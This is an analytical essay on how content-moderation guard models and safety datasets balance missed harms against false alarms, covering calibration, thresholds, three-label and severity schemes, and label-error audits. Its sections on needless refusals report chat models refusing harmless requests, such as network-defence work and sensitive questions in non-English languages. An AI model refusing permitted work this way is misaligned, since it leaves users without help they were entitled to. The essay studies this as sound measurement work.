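The rule for setting a threshold from *r* assumes accurate probabilities, but guard models don't produce them. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards, including both AEGIS models. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average error for any guard was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Most guards were overconfident, making most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence.

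Overconfidence matters most when the threshold is low. Suppose *r* = 10 and a guard estimates a 1% chance that a response is harmful, so the operator lets it through. If the guard's log-odds are twice as extreme as they should be, the true probability is about 9.1%, just over the threshold of 1/11. Dividing the log-odds by a constant (temperature scaling) can correct an error like this if the same constant suits all content, but in practice the errors vary too much. The permissive AEGIS guard had a calibration error of 8.2% on ToxicChat and 59.4% on the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Temperature scaling reduced its average error on prompts only from 22.0% to 21.7%.

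Testing different thresholds on held-out data, as Ling and Sheng suggest, removes the need for the formula. But the data has to resemble the inputs the guard will receive in use, which is hard to arrange when attackers keep changing their methods. A guard trained with *r* = 10 and a cut-off of 50% needs the same testing, because it makes the right decisions only if its weighted probabilities are accurate. Poor calibration is therefore not an argument for weighting. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for the neutral position, because they distort the estimated probabilities, and a threshold near zero leaves less room for distortion than one near a half.

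A second difficulty is that the probability of harm doesn't measure how bad the harm is. A mild insult may be 99% certain to break a strict rule against insults. Raising the threshold from 10% to 60% won't help an operator who wants to allow mild insults, because the higher threshold lets through doubtful cases rather than mild ones.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how guards perform when the policy on what counts as unsafe changes. Ding and colleagues sorted test items into five levels of severity and scored guards under a strict policy, where everything above the lowest level is unsafe, and a loose one, where only the top two levels are. For each policy, they gave each guard the threshold that worked best on separate validation data. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts still fell from 83.0% under the strict policy to 67.1% under the loose one. Part of this drop is expected,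 because half the items are unsafe under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall as unsafe items become rarer. But a guard that Ding and colleagues trained to predict severity on a scale from 0 to 100 fell only from 84.0% to 78.3% on the same items. Neutral labels may therefore need to record how harmful content is, not only whether it is harmful.

Adjusting the threshold also can't fix a model that never learned to recognise a rare harm. If a guard gives a nerve agent recipe the same score as a knitting pattern, every threshold that blocks the recipe also blocks the pattern. Elkan describes an extreme case in which a decision-tree program, trained on data where one class is rare, prunes the whole tree and assigns everything to the common class.

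This is the best reason to intervene during training, but the evidence that weighting or resampling helps is thin. Ziegler and colleagues found that repeating injurious examples improved their classifier, though not by a statistically significant amount. In the data that Andersen and colleagues studied, rebalancing clearly improved the ranking score in only one case, a model that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. That model had the largest dataset and the rarest outcome, at under 2% of cases. Its ranking score rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Collecting new examples of a rare harm is safer than repeating old ones because it adds information. It is also compatible with neutral labels, provided the developer corrects the probabilities for the changed base rate.

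The hardest case is a chat model that writes its own answers, because it produces no probability of harm that an operator could compare with a threshold. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) offers a partial solution. During training, each answer begins with a marker that shows whether it is a refusal or a normal response. The trained model assigns a probability to the refusal marker before it writes anything else, and the operator can set a threshold on that probability. The researchers also tried separate markers for five kinds of refusal, which would let an operator be stricter about some than others.

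A marker doesn't guarantee that the text after it matches, and its probability reflects how often responses in the training data refused similar requests, not how likely those requests are to cause harm. The marker also controls only whether the model refuses. The examples the model learned to imitate determine whether a long answer includes one dangerous detail. But the developer chose those examples and can apply a threshold to that choice too. With *r* = 10, a developer could leave each answer's estimated probability of harm unadjusted and train only on answers for which it is below 1/11.

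## The case against tolerating false-unsafe errors

Somebody has to choose *r*, whether the developer puts caution into the training weights or into the threshold. The argument for taking false-unsafe labels as seriously as false-safe ones is that developers who undercount false alarms will set *r* too high. There is good evidence that false alarms deprive users of useful help, mixed evidence that they burden some groups more than others, and little evidence that they drive users to less careful systems.

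### Why false alarms outnumber missed harms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter misses 10% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the rest, resulting in 100 missed harms and 9,990 false alarms. False alarms are more common because there are 999 times as many harmless requests, even though the filter's error rate on them is ten times lower. Of the 10,890 requests it flags, only 900, or 8%, are harmful. The two kinds of error do equal total damage only if *r* is about 100. If *r* is lower, the false alarms do more damage.

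Equal totals don't settle whether the filter should be stricter, because that depends on what the change would gain and lose. A stricter filter is worth having if

*r* > (rise in false-alarm rate ÷ fall in miss rate) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests)

Suppose a stricter version misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 3% of harmless ones. It prevents 50 missed harms and adds 19,980 false alarms, so *r* must be above about 400 to justify the change. On a test set that is half harmful, the same change looks worthwhile at any *r* above 0.4.

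The same problem affects training, because many safety datasets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. If one real request in 1,000 is unsafe, each safe example in a half-unsafe dataset stands for 999 times as many real requests as each unsafe one. By Elkan's base-rate formula, a developer with *r* = 100 who trains on this dataset and keeps a 50% cut-off should give unsafe examples about a tenth of the weight of safe ones, rather than 100 times as much. This assumes that the safe examples resemble ordinary harmless requests. Developers often choose safe examples that look dangerous, so the right weight for unsafe examples is probably higher.

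### Which way current filters err

Safe RLHF trains a chat model using a reward model, which rates how helpful a response is, and a cost model, which rates how harmful it is. A cost above zero counts as unsafe. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the cost model on 1,000 labelled responses from Safe RLHF's own test data. They trained their competing cost model, CS-RLHF, on the same training data for this comparison.

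| Cost model | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 534 of 534 | 422 of 466 |
| CS-RLHF | 526 of 534 | 22 of 466 |

The older model misses eight fewer harms but raises 400 more false alarms, so it is the better of the two only if *r* is above 50. This threshold applies to a test set in which 53% of responses are unsafe. If one response in 1,000 were unsafe, *r* would have to be above about 57,000.

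Pandit and colleagues attribute the older cost model's false alarms to its training on pairs, not to a heavy weight on missed harms. The model learns partly by predicting which of two responses is more harmful. When both are harmless, training still pushes one score above the other, and sometimes above zero, where it counts as unsafe. Five responses to a prompt give five safe/unsafe labels but ten pairs, so the pairs can outweigh the labels. Their worked example assumes that every pair pushes the same safe response's score up, although a comparison with an unsafe response would push it down. The example therefore shows that training on pairs can cause false alarms, but not that it caused all 422. They also compare the models at only one cut-off each, and a higher cut-off might have removed many of the older model's false alarms.

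The false alarms don't seem to have made the chat model safer either. When Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model and left the rest of Safe RLHF unchanged, the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and the share they judged both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. The prompts came from the researchers' own dataset, which may have favoured their model.

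Guard models don't generally lean towards false alarms. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, on final responses, and on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Three large models set the labels by majority vote, and people checked the cases where no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 2 and both sizes of Google's ShieldGemma had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates. Six guards had the opposite problem: Llama Guard 1, the larger Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

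A few guards had similar rates for both errors. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. On final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.6% and flagged 14.8%. But 57% of the prompts in TRACE are unsafe. If only 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, PolyGuard would miss 96 of them at these rates and raise about 91,000 false alarms, so nearly all its mistakes would be on harmless requests. An operator might well see a similar false-alarm rate, because Wu and colleagues drew their safe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

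### What a needless refusal costs

How often current chat models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older benchmark with harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Test designers write such prompts to provoke refusals, so neither range estimates the refusal rate in ordinary use.

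The same paper separates refusals by the model from requests that a filter blocks before they reach the model. Of 7,664 harmless and harmful prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, an input filter blocked 794 and the model refused another 790. The source datasets classed 517 of the blocked prompts as harmless. Errors in a filter can therefore matter as much to users as errors in the chat model.

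Users dislike refusals. In the experiment behind *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers), and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised their average satisfaction score from 1.23 to 1.91. Satisfaction is a poor measure of how much refusals harm users, though, because a made-up answer may satisfy a user more than a refusal and still leave them worse off.

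Users' behaviour is better evidence. Chatbots' wording is partly random, so the same prompt sometimes gets an answer and sometimes a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing near-identical prompts in the logs of 15 chat models and checking whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

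With Koala-13b, users who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than those who got an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. Some persist, however, and in one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

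These figures do not measure the effect of a false alarm, because Kireyev looked only at prompts with some sign of risk and did not separate needless refusals from justified ones. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and many of the models date from 2023 and 2024.

The claim that refusals drive people to less careful systems is still a conjecture. Kireyev measured whether users carried on with a conversation, not whether they closed their accounts or where they went next. Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Refusals on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate there from 36% to 8%. People who vote against a refusal might also switch to a model that refuses less, but switching takes more effort than voting. Even if many users did switch, the harm would depend on what they asked the other system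 to do.

### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms mostly affect people with harmless reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines requests from people who defend computer networks. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made a refusal 2.72 times as likely, and telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more common. The paper argues that attackers avoid these refusals by using models without safeguards. That is true of attackers who have such models, but the argument doesn't establish how many do or how good the models are.

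An average refusal rate can hide a concentration of false-unsafe errors on sensitive subjects. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank picture to text prompts sent to four commercial models. For three of the four, refusals of neutral requests rose by at most two percentage points. But for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini. A user who attaches a photograph to a harmless question about privacy or self-harm could also be refused more often.

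The picture also made some models safer, cutting the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. However, one openly available model complied with only 2% of harmful requests without the picture, so adding it could prevent at most two missed harms per 100 harmful requests. The picture still raised that model's refusal rate on the harmless requests by 29 points. Even if harmful requests were as common as sensitive harmless ones, this extra caution would be worthwhile only if *r* were at least 14.5.

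Language is another possible source of unfairness. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four chat models with copies whose weights were edited to remove the tendency to refuse. They gave each pair harmless questions that look dangerous, in English and five other languages (Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai). A separate model judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is roughly how often the judge preferred the edited copy. The table gives the average safety cost in the other five languages minus that in English, in percentage points. Longer answers can look more helpful, so the last column covers only pairs of answers of similar length.

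| Model | All answers | Similar length only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more for people who don't use English, but only two of their four models support this. For those two, the gap seems to come mainly from sensitive subjects. On ordinary questions it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and vanished for Qwen2.5. Much of the loss in helpfulness also didn't show up in refusal rates. On the two easier sets of questions, the safety-trained models usually refused more often than the edited copies, but the difference was generally much smaller than the loss in helpfulness. When both versions answered, the most common reason for preferring one answer was that its information was more usable or more complete.

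Qwen3 raised more false alarms for English speakers than for speakers of other languages. The researchers suggest that its safety training does not take effect outside English, which would leave those other users with fewer false alarms but also less protection. Their figures only weakly support this. On a set of harmful requests, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

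A separate experiment by Yoon and colleagues, using a smaller Qwen3 model, is more informative about training data. They trained two versions that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one and ordinary instructions in several languages for the other. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The language of the safety data may therefore influence which speakers are affected most, although the result comes from a single model family.

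### When rare catastrophes outweigh the count

The main reply is the severity argument, which holds that a few missed harms may do most of the damage. In the example with a million requests, suppose 99 of the 100 missed harms each do as much damage as one false alarm, and the last does as much as 100,000. The average missed harm is then about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and missed harms do ten times as much total damage as false alarms. An auditor who read ten of the missed requests at random would have a 90% chance of seeing only mild ones.

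This arithmetic is correct, but it depends on how often answering a request for weapons advice does damage, which nobody has measured. An answer does damage only if someone acts on it and could not have managed without it. False alarms may also cause rare disasters, for example if a refusal stops a hospital's security team from fixing a vulnerability in its network. That too is speculation, and such cases would have to be common or very severe to match a weapon that kills thousands.

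A high average *r* also doesn't justify equal strictness on every subject, because harms differ so much in severity. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model to reduce false alarms, cutting blocks by about 85%, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone cause serious harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

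The count of false alarms is the better guide for a filter that covers all of a chatbot's traffic, where harmful requests are rare and mostly mild. Severity matters more where one success could kill many people and the attacker needs the model's help. Missed harms also matter more when a high proportion of the requests a filter sees are harmful, such as when it checks only accounts flagged by other systems. If one request in ten is harmful, a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of the rest will miss 10,000 harmful requests and raise 9,000 false alarms per million requests. The totals are then equal at an *r* of 0.9 instead of 100.

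## The case for more than two labels

For a lot of content, whether it is safe depends on who is asking or which rules apply, but the arguments so far assume that each piece is truly safe or truly unsafe. Ding and colleagues point out that X permits consensual adult content if it is properly labelled, while some communities on Reddit require posts suitable for a general audience. An annotator who marks a properly labelled erotic story "unsafe" would be right under those communities' rules but wrong under X's.

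On this view, many apparent label errors are disagreements about policy or context. Weighting one kind of error more heavily cannot settle these disagreements, so the data needs a way to record them.

### Disagreement and error

Ding and colleagues' test set shows how easily one can look like the other. Half of its items are unsafe under the strict policy and a quarter are unsafe under the loose one, so the label depends on the policy for a quarter of the items.

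Suppose annotators apply the strict policy perfectly, and an operator with the loose policy checks 100 of their labels. The operator considers 75 of the items safe, but 25 of those have unsafe labels, so the false-unsafe rate *b* appears to be 33%. If annotators instead apply the loose policy perfectly and a strict operator checks their work, 25 of the 50 items that the operator considers unsafe have safe labels, so the false-safe rate *a* appears to be 50%, even though nobody has made a mistake in either case. Ding and colleagues chose this mix of severities deliberately, and ordinary data would probably give lower rates.

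Giving unsafe labels more weight would suit the strict operator but not the lenient one. It also wouldn't help when policies differ by subject. A dating app might allow explicit sexual content and ban advice on firearms, while a hunting forum does the reverse, but a single weight makes a guard stricter or looser on both subjects at once.

Some disputed labels are wrong, however. The BeaverTails reply about hacking Amazon, for example, is safe under any sensible policy. One way to tell wrong labels from cases the policy leaves open is to give new annotators the policy and any missing context and have them relabel the item. If they agree with one another but not with the original label, that label was wrong under the policy, and if they still disagree, the policy leaves the case open. Estimates of *a* and *b* like those for BeaverTails don't separate wrong labels from open cases.

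### How Qwen3Guard finds controversial content

Qwen3Guard, the guard from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has three verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. The team did not ask people to decide which training examples were controversial. It used disagreements between models instead:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two guards on half A, one strict and one loose, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples.
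3. Have both guards label half B, and mark an item "controversial" if their verdicts conflict.
4. Repeat the process with the halves swapped.
5. Use a teacher model to refine the resulting labels.

Splitting the data means that no guard labels an example it trained on. Otherwise a guard might repeat wrong labels that it had memorised.

In describing the second step, the team calls the guard trained on extra safe examples strict, even though it found that such examples make a guard more permissive, as Elkan's base-rate formula predicts. The two names may have been swapped, but that wouldn't change which items count as controversial, because the guards disagree on the same items whatever they are called.

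The formula also shows that the third label covers a range of probabilities set by the two guards' training ratios. Suppose one guard trains on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, the other trains on the reverse, and both use a 50% cut-off. If their probabilities are accurate, the first flags content that would have more than a 67% chance of being unsafe in an evenly mixed dataset, and the second flags anything above 33%. Content between 33% and 67% gets the controversial label. Moving the two ratios further apart would widen this range and produce more controversial labels from the same data.

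For content with an even mix, those two thresholds correspond to cost ratios of 0.5 and 2. An operator with *r* = 20 needs a threshold of about 5%, far inside the range that both guards label safe. Three labels therefore let operators choose between two thresholds, which may not include the one they need.

### One guard under two policies

Operators can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode scores higher, with 81.3 compared to 68.8 in strict mode.

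These scores limit *f*, the share of controversial prompts that each benchmark labels unsafe. Switching from loose to strict mode only adds the controversial prompts to those flagged, so the strict F1 score is a weighted average of the loose F1 score and 2*f*. On Aegis, the score rises to 91.4%, so 2*f* must be above 91.4% and *f* above about 46%. On OpenAI's set, the score falls to 68.8%, so *f* must be below about 34%.

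The most likely explanation is that Aegis applies a stricter policy, which is also the Qwen Team's interpretation. But the two benchmarks contain different prompts, and the controversial ones in Aegis may be more harmful. Having the same annotators label both sets under both policies would settle the question.

The choice of mode matters less for responses than for prompts. Across seven response benchmarks, the largest gap between the modes is 6.3 points, compared with 15.4 for prompts. The team suggests that some benchmarks allow borderline prompts because the chat model may still answer them safely, while others block anything risky before the model sees it. If so, part of the disagreement about prompts is about where to intervene rather than how harmful the content is.

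To test whether the third label helped, the team also trained a 4-billion-parameter guard without it. The table gives F1 scores on prompts, with averages calculated from the individual scores.

| Test set | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
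| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

In either mode, the three-label guard is slightly worse on average than the two-label one. It does better only when somebody picks the better mode for each test set, which raises its average to 89.4. The 8-billion-parameter guard's reported average of 90.0 also depends on picking the mode this way. With either mode alone, that guard averages about 86.

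An operator who knows which policy applies can make the same choice, so the advantage is real. But the two-label guard has only one score per test set, and using a different threshold for each set might have improved its scores just as much. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that guards should be adjustable but doesn't show that they need a third label.

Refining the labels with the teacher model had a much smaller effect than changing the mode. It raised the average F1 score on prompts by about 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode, which the team attributes to removing noisy annotations. Labeling policy may therefore affect these scores more than labeling mistakes do, but the comparison is rough because the teacher may have left many mistakes in place.

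### Doubt that looks like controversy

Two models can disagree about an item because reasonable people would, or because the item is hard for the models. Qwen3Guard's prompt defines a controversial response as one that could become risky or offensive "depending on context or audience", but the first four steps of the labelling process don't check whether a response meets that definition.

Results in other languages suggest that the label often reflects the guard's own uncertainty. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter guard's F1 scores in five languages on RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of harmful prompts.

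| Language | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Korean | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |

In strict mode, the guard does nearly as well in Arabic as in English. In loose mode, its Arabic score is about half its strict-mode score, so it must be labelling many harmful Arabic prompts controversial instead of unsafe. Cultural differences could explain some of this, but lower confidence in its Arabic classifications would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, an operator who chooses loose mode to tolerate dark humour in English may lose much of the protection in Arabic.

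Human annotators can also use a middle label to express doubt. *Aegis2.0* keeps the "Needs Caution" label from the first AEGIS dataset. The newer guidelines recommend it when there isn't enough context to judge a text, or when annotators are "not sure whether it is toxic or not". The developers mention a third use, for grey areas such as dark humour, which users of a gaming assistant might tolerate more than business users.

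Only the last use is clearly about policy. More context could resolve the first, and a better-trained annotator could resolve many cases of the second. An annotator who is tired or reluctant to make a difficult decision can also use the label to avoid deciding. Inter-annotator agreement was about 74%, but this figure doesn't measure how often people used the label for the wrong reason.

Overuse of "Needs Caution" matters because developers usually turn the three labels back into two. *Aegis2.0* converts "Needs Caution" to "safe" in all its reported experiments and leaves the stricter version for future work. Suppose one annotator marks a conversation as a threat and two choose "Needs Caution". The conversation becomes safe training data although nobody called it safe, and if it really is a threat, that label is a false-safe error. Its response would also keep the safe label, because the panel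 of language models would not check it.

### Grading severity

Another option is to record how bad the harm is. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues divide unsafe answers into minor, moderate and severe harm, and give examples for 19 subjects. Under insults, for example, verbally attacking one person is minor, while organised defamation of a social group that escalates into violence is severe. Some subjects don't have all three levels, since human trafficking is never classed as minor and copyright infringement is never classed as severe.

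These severity levels would let an operator block severe and moderate harm but allow minor insults. Moving a threshold on the probability of harm cannot do this reliably. However, only answers labeled unsafe get a severity level, so the levels don't create a middle ground between safe and unsafe, and an answer with a false-safe label has no level.

Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on the severity labels. It does worst on minor harm:

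| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The model correctly labels fewer than half of the minor cases, and nearly half of the answers it labels minor belong in another category. Policies are most likely to differ over minor harm, so an operator who wants to allow it would get little help from this model. The low score may be partly due to the small number of minor examples.

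The annotation guidelines are also inconsistent about where minor harm ends. They define it as harm that doesn't break the law and that people can handle without outside help. Yet one of their examples is advice to lure a schoolmate into a secluded alley and beat him with an iron rod. They classify this as minor because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. An operator who relied on the definition and chose to allow minor harm would also allow this advice.

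Finer labels give annotators more ways to disagree. Ding and colleagues used five levels of severity and had a language model suggest each item's category and level, which people then checked. The model and the human annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. The suggestions raised each annotator's output from about 25 items an hour to 90, but annotators working that fast may accept some suggestions they would otherwise have rejected.

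A guard could instead take the operator's policy as input and give a yes-or-no answer. Ding and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-5 written rules for each policy, but its F1 score on their test set still varied by more than 8% between its best and worst policies. As with Qwen3Guard, part of the variation may reflect the changing share of unsafe items. Written rules can differ by subject, which the dating app and the hunting forum need. Qwen3Guard offers a cruder version of this because it labels the type of harm as well as giving a verdict, so an operator could block controversial content about weapons and allow controversial sexual content.

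### Somebody still has to decide

A third label postpones the choice between the two errors until somebody has to allow or block the content. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, *qwen3 guard*, a software library that runs the guard rejects controversial content unless the developer turns off a setting called "strict". The library also gives each verdict a risk score: 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 1 for unsafe. A developer who mistook these scores for probabilities would block all controversial content at any *r* above 1, whether a missed harm was twice or a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

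The Qwen Team had to make the same choice when it used the guard to train a chat model. In one version, the model received a reward of 1 if the guard labeled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A controversial answer therefore received 0, the same as an unsafe one. Anyone who used that chat model would get the strict policy without having chosen it.

Postponing the decision is useful if the operator knows more than the annotator did, for example that the users are adults or that they work in network security. A third label is also useful if there is a third thing to do, such as asking the user to clarify or sending the case to a human reviewer. Suppose review always reaches the right answer and costs *c* times as much as a false alarm. By the same reasoning that gave the threshold of 1/(1 + *r*), review is the cheapest option when

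*c*/*r* < *p* < 1 − *c*

With *r* = 10 and *c* = 0.3, the operator should review any item whose probability of being unsafe is between 3% and 70%. With *r* = 2, the range is 15% to 70%. The best range for the middle category therefore depends on *r* and the cost of review, which the annotators don't know. Each operator can calculate its own range if annotators give a probability, but not if they give a fixed "controversial" label.

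Adding more labels also doesn't correct labelling mistakes by itself. Ding and colleagues trained a guard to predict severity from 0 to 100. Its training scores came from a language model and were then adjusted to fit existing safe/unsafe labels, by rescaling each score into the range for its label. Suppose the range for safe content is 0 to 40, and the language model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 95. If the instructions have a false-safe label, their score becomes 0.95 × 40 = 38, just below the guard's default threshold of 40. The adjustment improved agreement with human annotators overall, so it seems to have improved scores more often than it made them worse. But in this example, the labelling error would teach the guard to rate a dangerous text as merely borderline.

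## Which errors safety datasets contain, and how quality scores count them

The damage from false-safe and false-unsafe labels depends partly on how common each kind is. The broadest evidence comes from an audit that Zhu and colleagues presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their algorithm flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels in 11 datasets as wrong, but people checked only a small sample of the flags. Audits from 2026 found more bad labels, many of which come from how developers build or read a dataset rather than from careless annotators.

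### Estimating error rates from similar texts

Zhu and colleagues had no true labels, so they estimated the error rates from how often similar texts carry the same label. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each text, the algorithm then finds the two others whose numbers are closest. They assumed that all three texts share a true label, so any disagreement between their labels must be an error.

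With two labels there are three unknowns: the false-safe rate *a*, the false-unsafe rate *b*, and the share of texts that are truly unsafe, *π*. If annotators make their errors independently, these determine how often unsafe labels occur together:

- one text labelled unsafe: *π*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *π*)*b*
- a text and its nearest neighbour both labelled unsafe: *π*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *π*)*b*²
- a text and both neighbours labelled unsafe: *π*(1 − *a*)³ + (1 − *π*)*b*³

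The algorithm counts how often each pattern of labels occurs and searches for the values that fit the counts best.

For example, if half the texts are unsafe, *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, then 55% of single texts, 42.5% of pairs and 36.9% of triples have only unsafe labels. Without errors, all three figures would be equal, so the lower figure for pairs shows that some labels are wrong. It doesn't show which kind of error they contain, because the figures for single texts and pairs would be the same if *a* were 0, *b* were about 28% and about 38% of texts were unsafe. Only the figure for triples would differ, at 39.0% instead of 36.9%. Estimates of the split between false-safe and false-unsafe errors can therefore depend on a difference of about two percentage points, which small failures of the assumptions could easily produce.

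The assumption that similar texts share a true label is unreliable for safety data. "You cannot legally hack Amazon" and "You can easily hack Amazon" are similar sentences, but the second may be the start of a harmful answer. The algorithm would treat correct labels on such texts as a disagreement, which makes the estimated error rates too high. It can also miss errors when annotators wrongly mark every text of a certain type as safe, because the neighbours' labels all agree.

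The algorithm scores each label by how well it matches the labels of similar texts. It then ranks the safe and unsafe labels separately and flags those with the lowest scores in each group. The estimated rates determine how many it should flag. In an evenly split dataset with the BeaverTails rates, 11.6% of safe labels and 14.8% of unsafe labels would be wrong. The algorithm flagged 7.0% of all BeaverTails labels, about half as many as these rates imply, and Zhu and colleagues describe their cleaning as conservative.

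### What the audit found

Seven of the 11 datasets are versions of Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that annotators rated for seven kinds of offensiveness. The other four consist of conversations with AI assistants.

| Dataset | False-unsafe rate *b* (%) | False-safe rate *a* (%) | Labels flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments: toxicity | 29.7 | 22.7 | 4.8 |
| Comments: severe toxicity | 26.5 | 35.7 | 5.4 |
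| Comments: obscene | 36.9 | 27.4 | 2.2 |
| Comments: sexually explicit | 34.1 | 12.7 | 2.4 |
| Comments: identity attack | 27.1 | 17.9 | 5.7 |
| Comments: insult | 30.4 | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| Comments: threat | 32.9 | 18.4 | 4.0 |
| BeaverTails | 15.4 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8 | 50.2 | 15.1 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4 | 18.7 | 12.4 |

The estimated false-unsafe rate is higher than the estimated false-safe rate in eight of the datasets. The false-safe rate is higher for severe toxicity, for Red-Team by a small margin, and for Harmless by only 0.4 points.

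Many of the flags in the two most-flagged datasets result from the audit itself. Each entry in Anthropic Harmless contains two conversations and a mark showing which is less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split these pairs and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". This creates a false-safe label when both conversations are harmful and a false-unsafe label when both are harmless. One conversation labelled "harmless" gives advice on drugging someone at a bar.

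The two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last reply, so a conversation's nearest neighbour is likely to be its former partner, which always has the opposite label. This is why both estimated error rates are close to 50%, the rate expected if the labels were random. When Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs together and asked only which conversation was worse, their algorithm flagged 5.4% of the pairs.

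Red-Team's original ratings describe the harmfulness of whole conversations. Zhu and colleagues split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the conversation it came from. In one flagged exchange, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help they need. The exchange's "harmful" label must refer to something else in the conversation. Without Harmless and Red-Team, the average share of flagged labels falls from 6.16% to about 4.5%.

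The estimates for Civil Comments contradict the data. If annotators marked 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic ones as toxic, at least 29.7% of all comments would have a toxic label, but only about 14% do. Because most comments are harmless, these rates also imply that most errors are false-unsafe, yet in a sample of 1,000 flagged toxicity labels, 903 were suspected false-safe labels. The table therefore can't show which error is more common in Civil Comments. The BeaverTails and SafeRLHF estimates don't have this problem, because those datasets' labels are split fairly evenly between safe and unsafe.

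### How often people agreed with the flags

Zhu and colleagues asked annotators to recheck 2,000 toxicity labels in Civil Comments, half of which an algorithm had flagged as likely errors. The annotators agreed that 415 of the 1,000 flagged labels were wrong. They confirmed 73 of the 97 suspected false-unsafe errors (75%) but only 342 of the 903 suspected false-safe ones (38%). By their judgement, changing every flagged label automatically would correct 415 labels and make 585 correct ones wrong. It would mark 561 harmless comments as toxic while correcting 342 false-safe labels.

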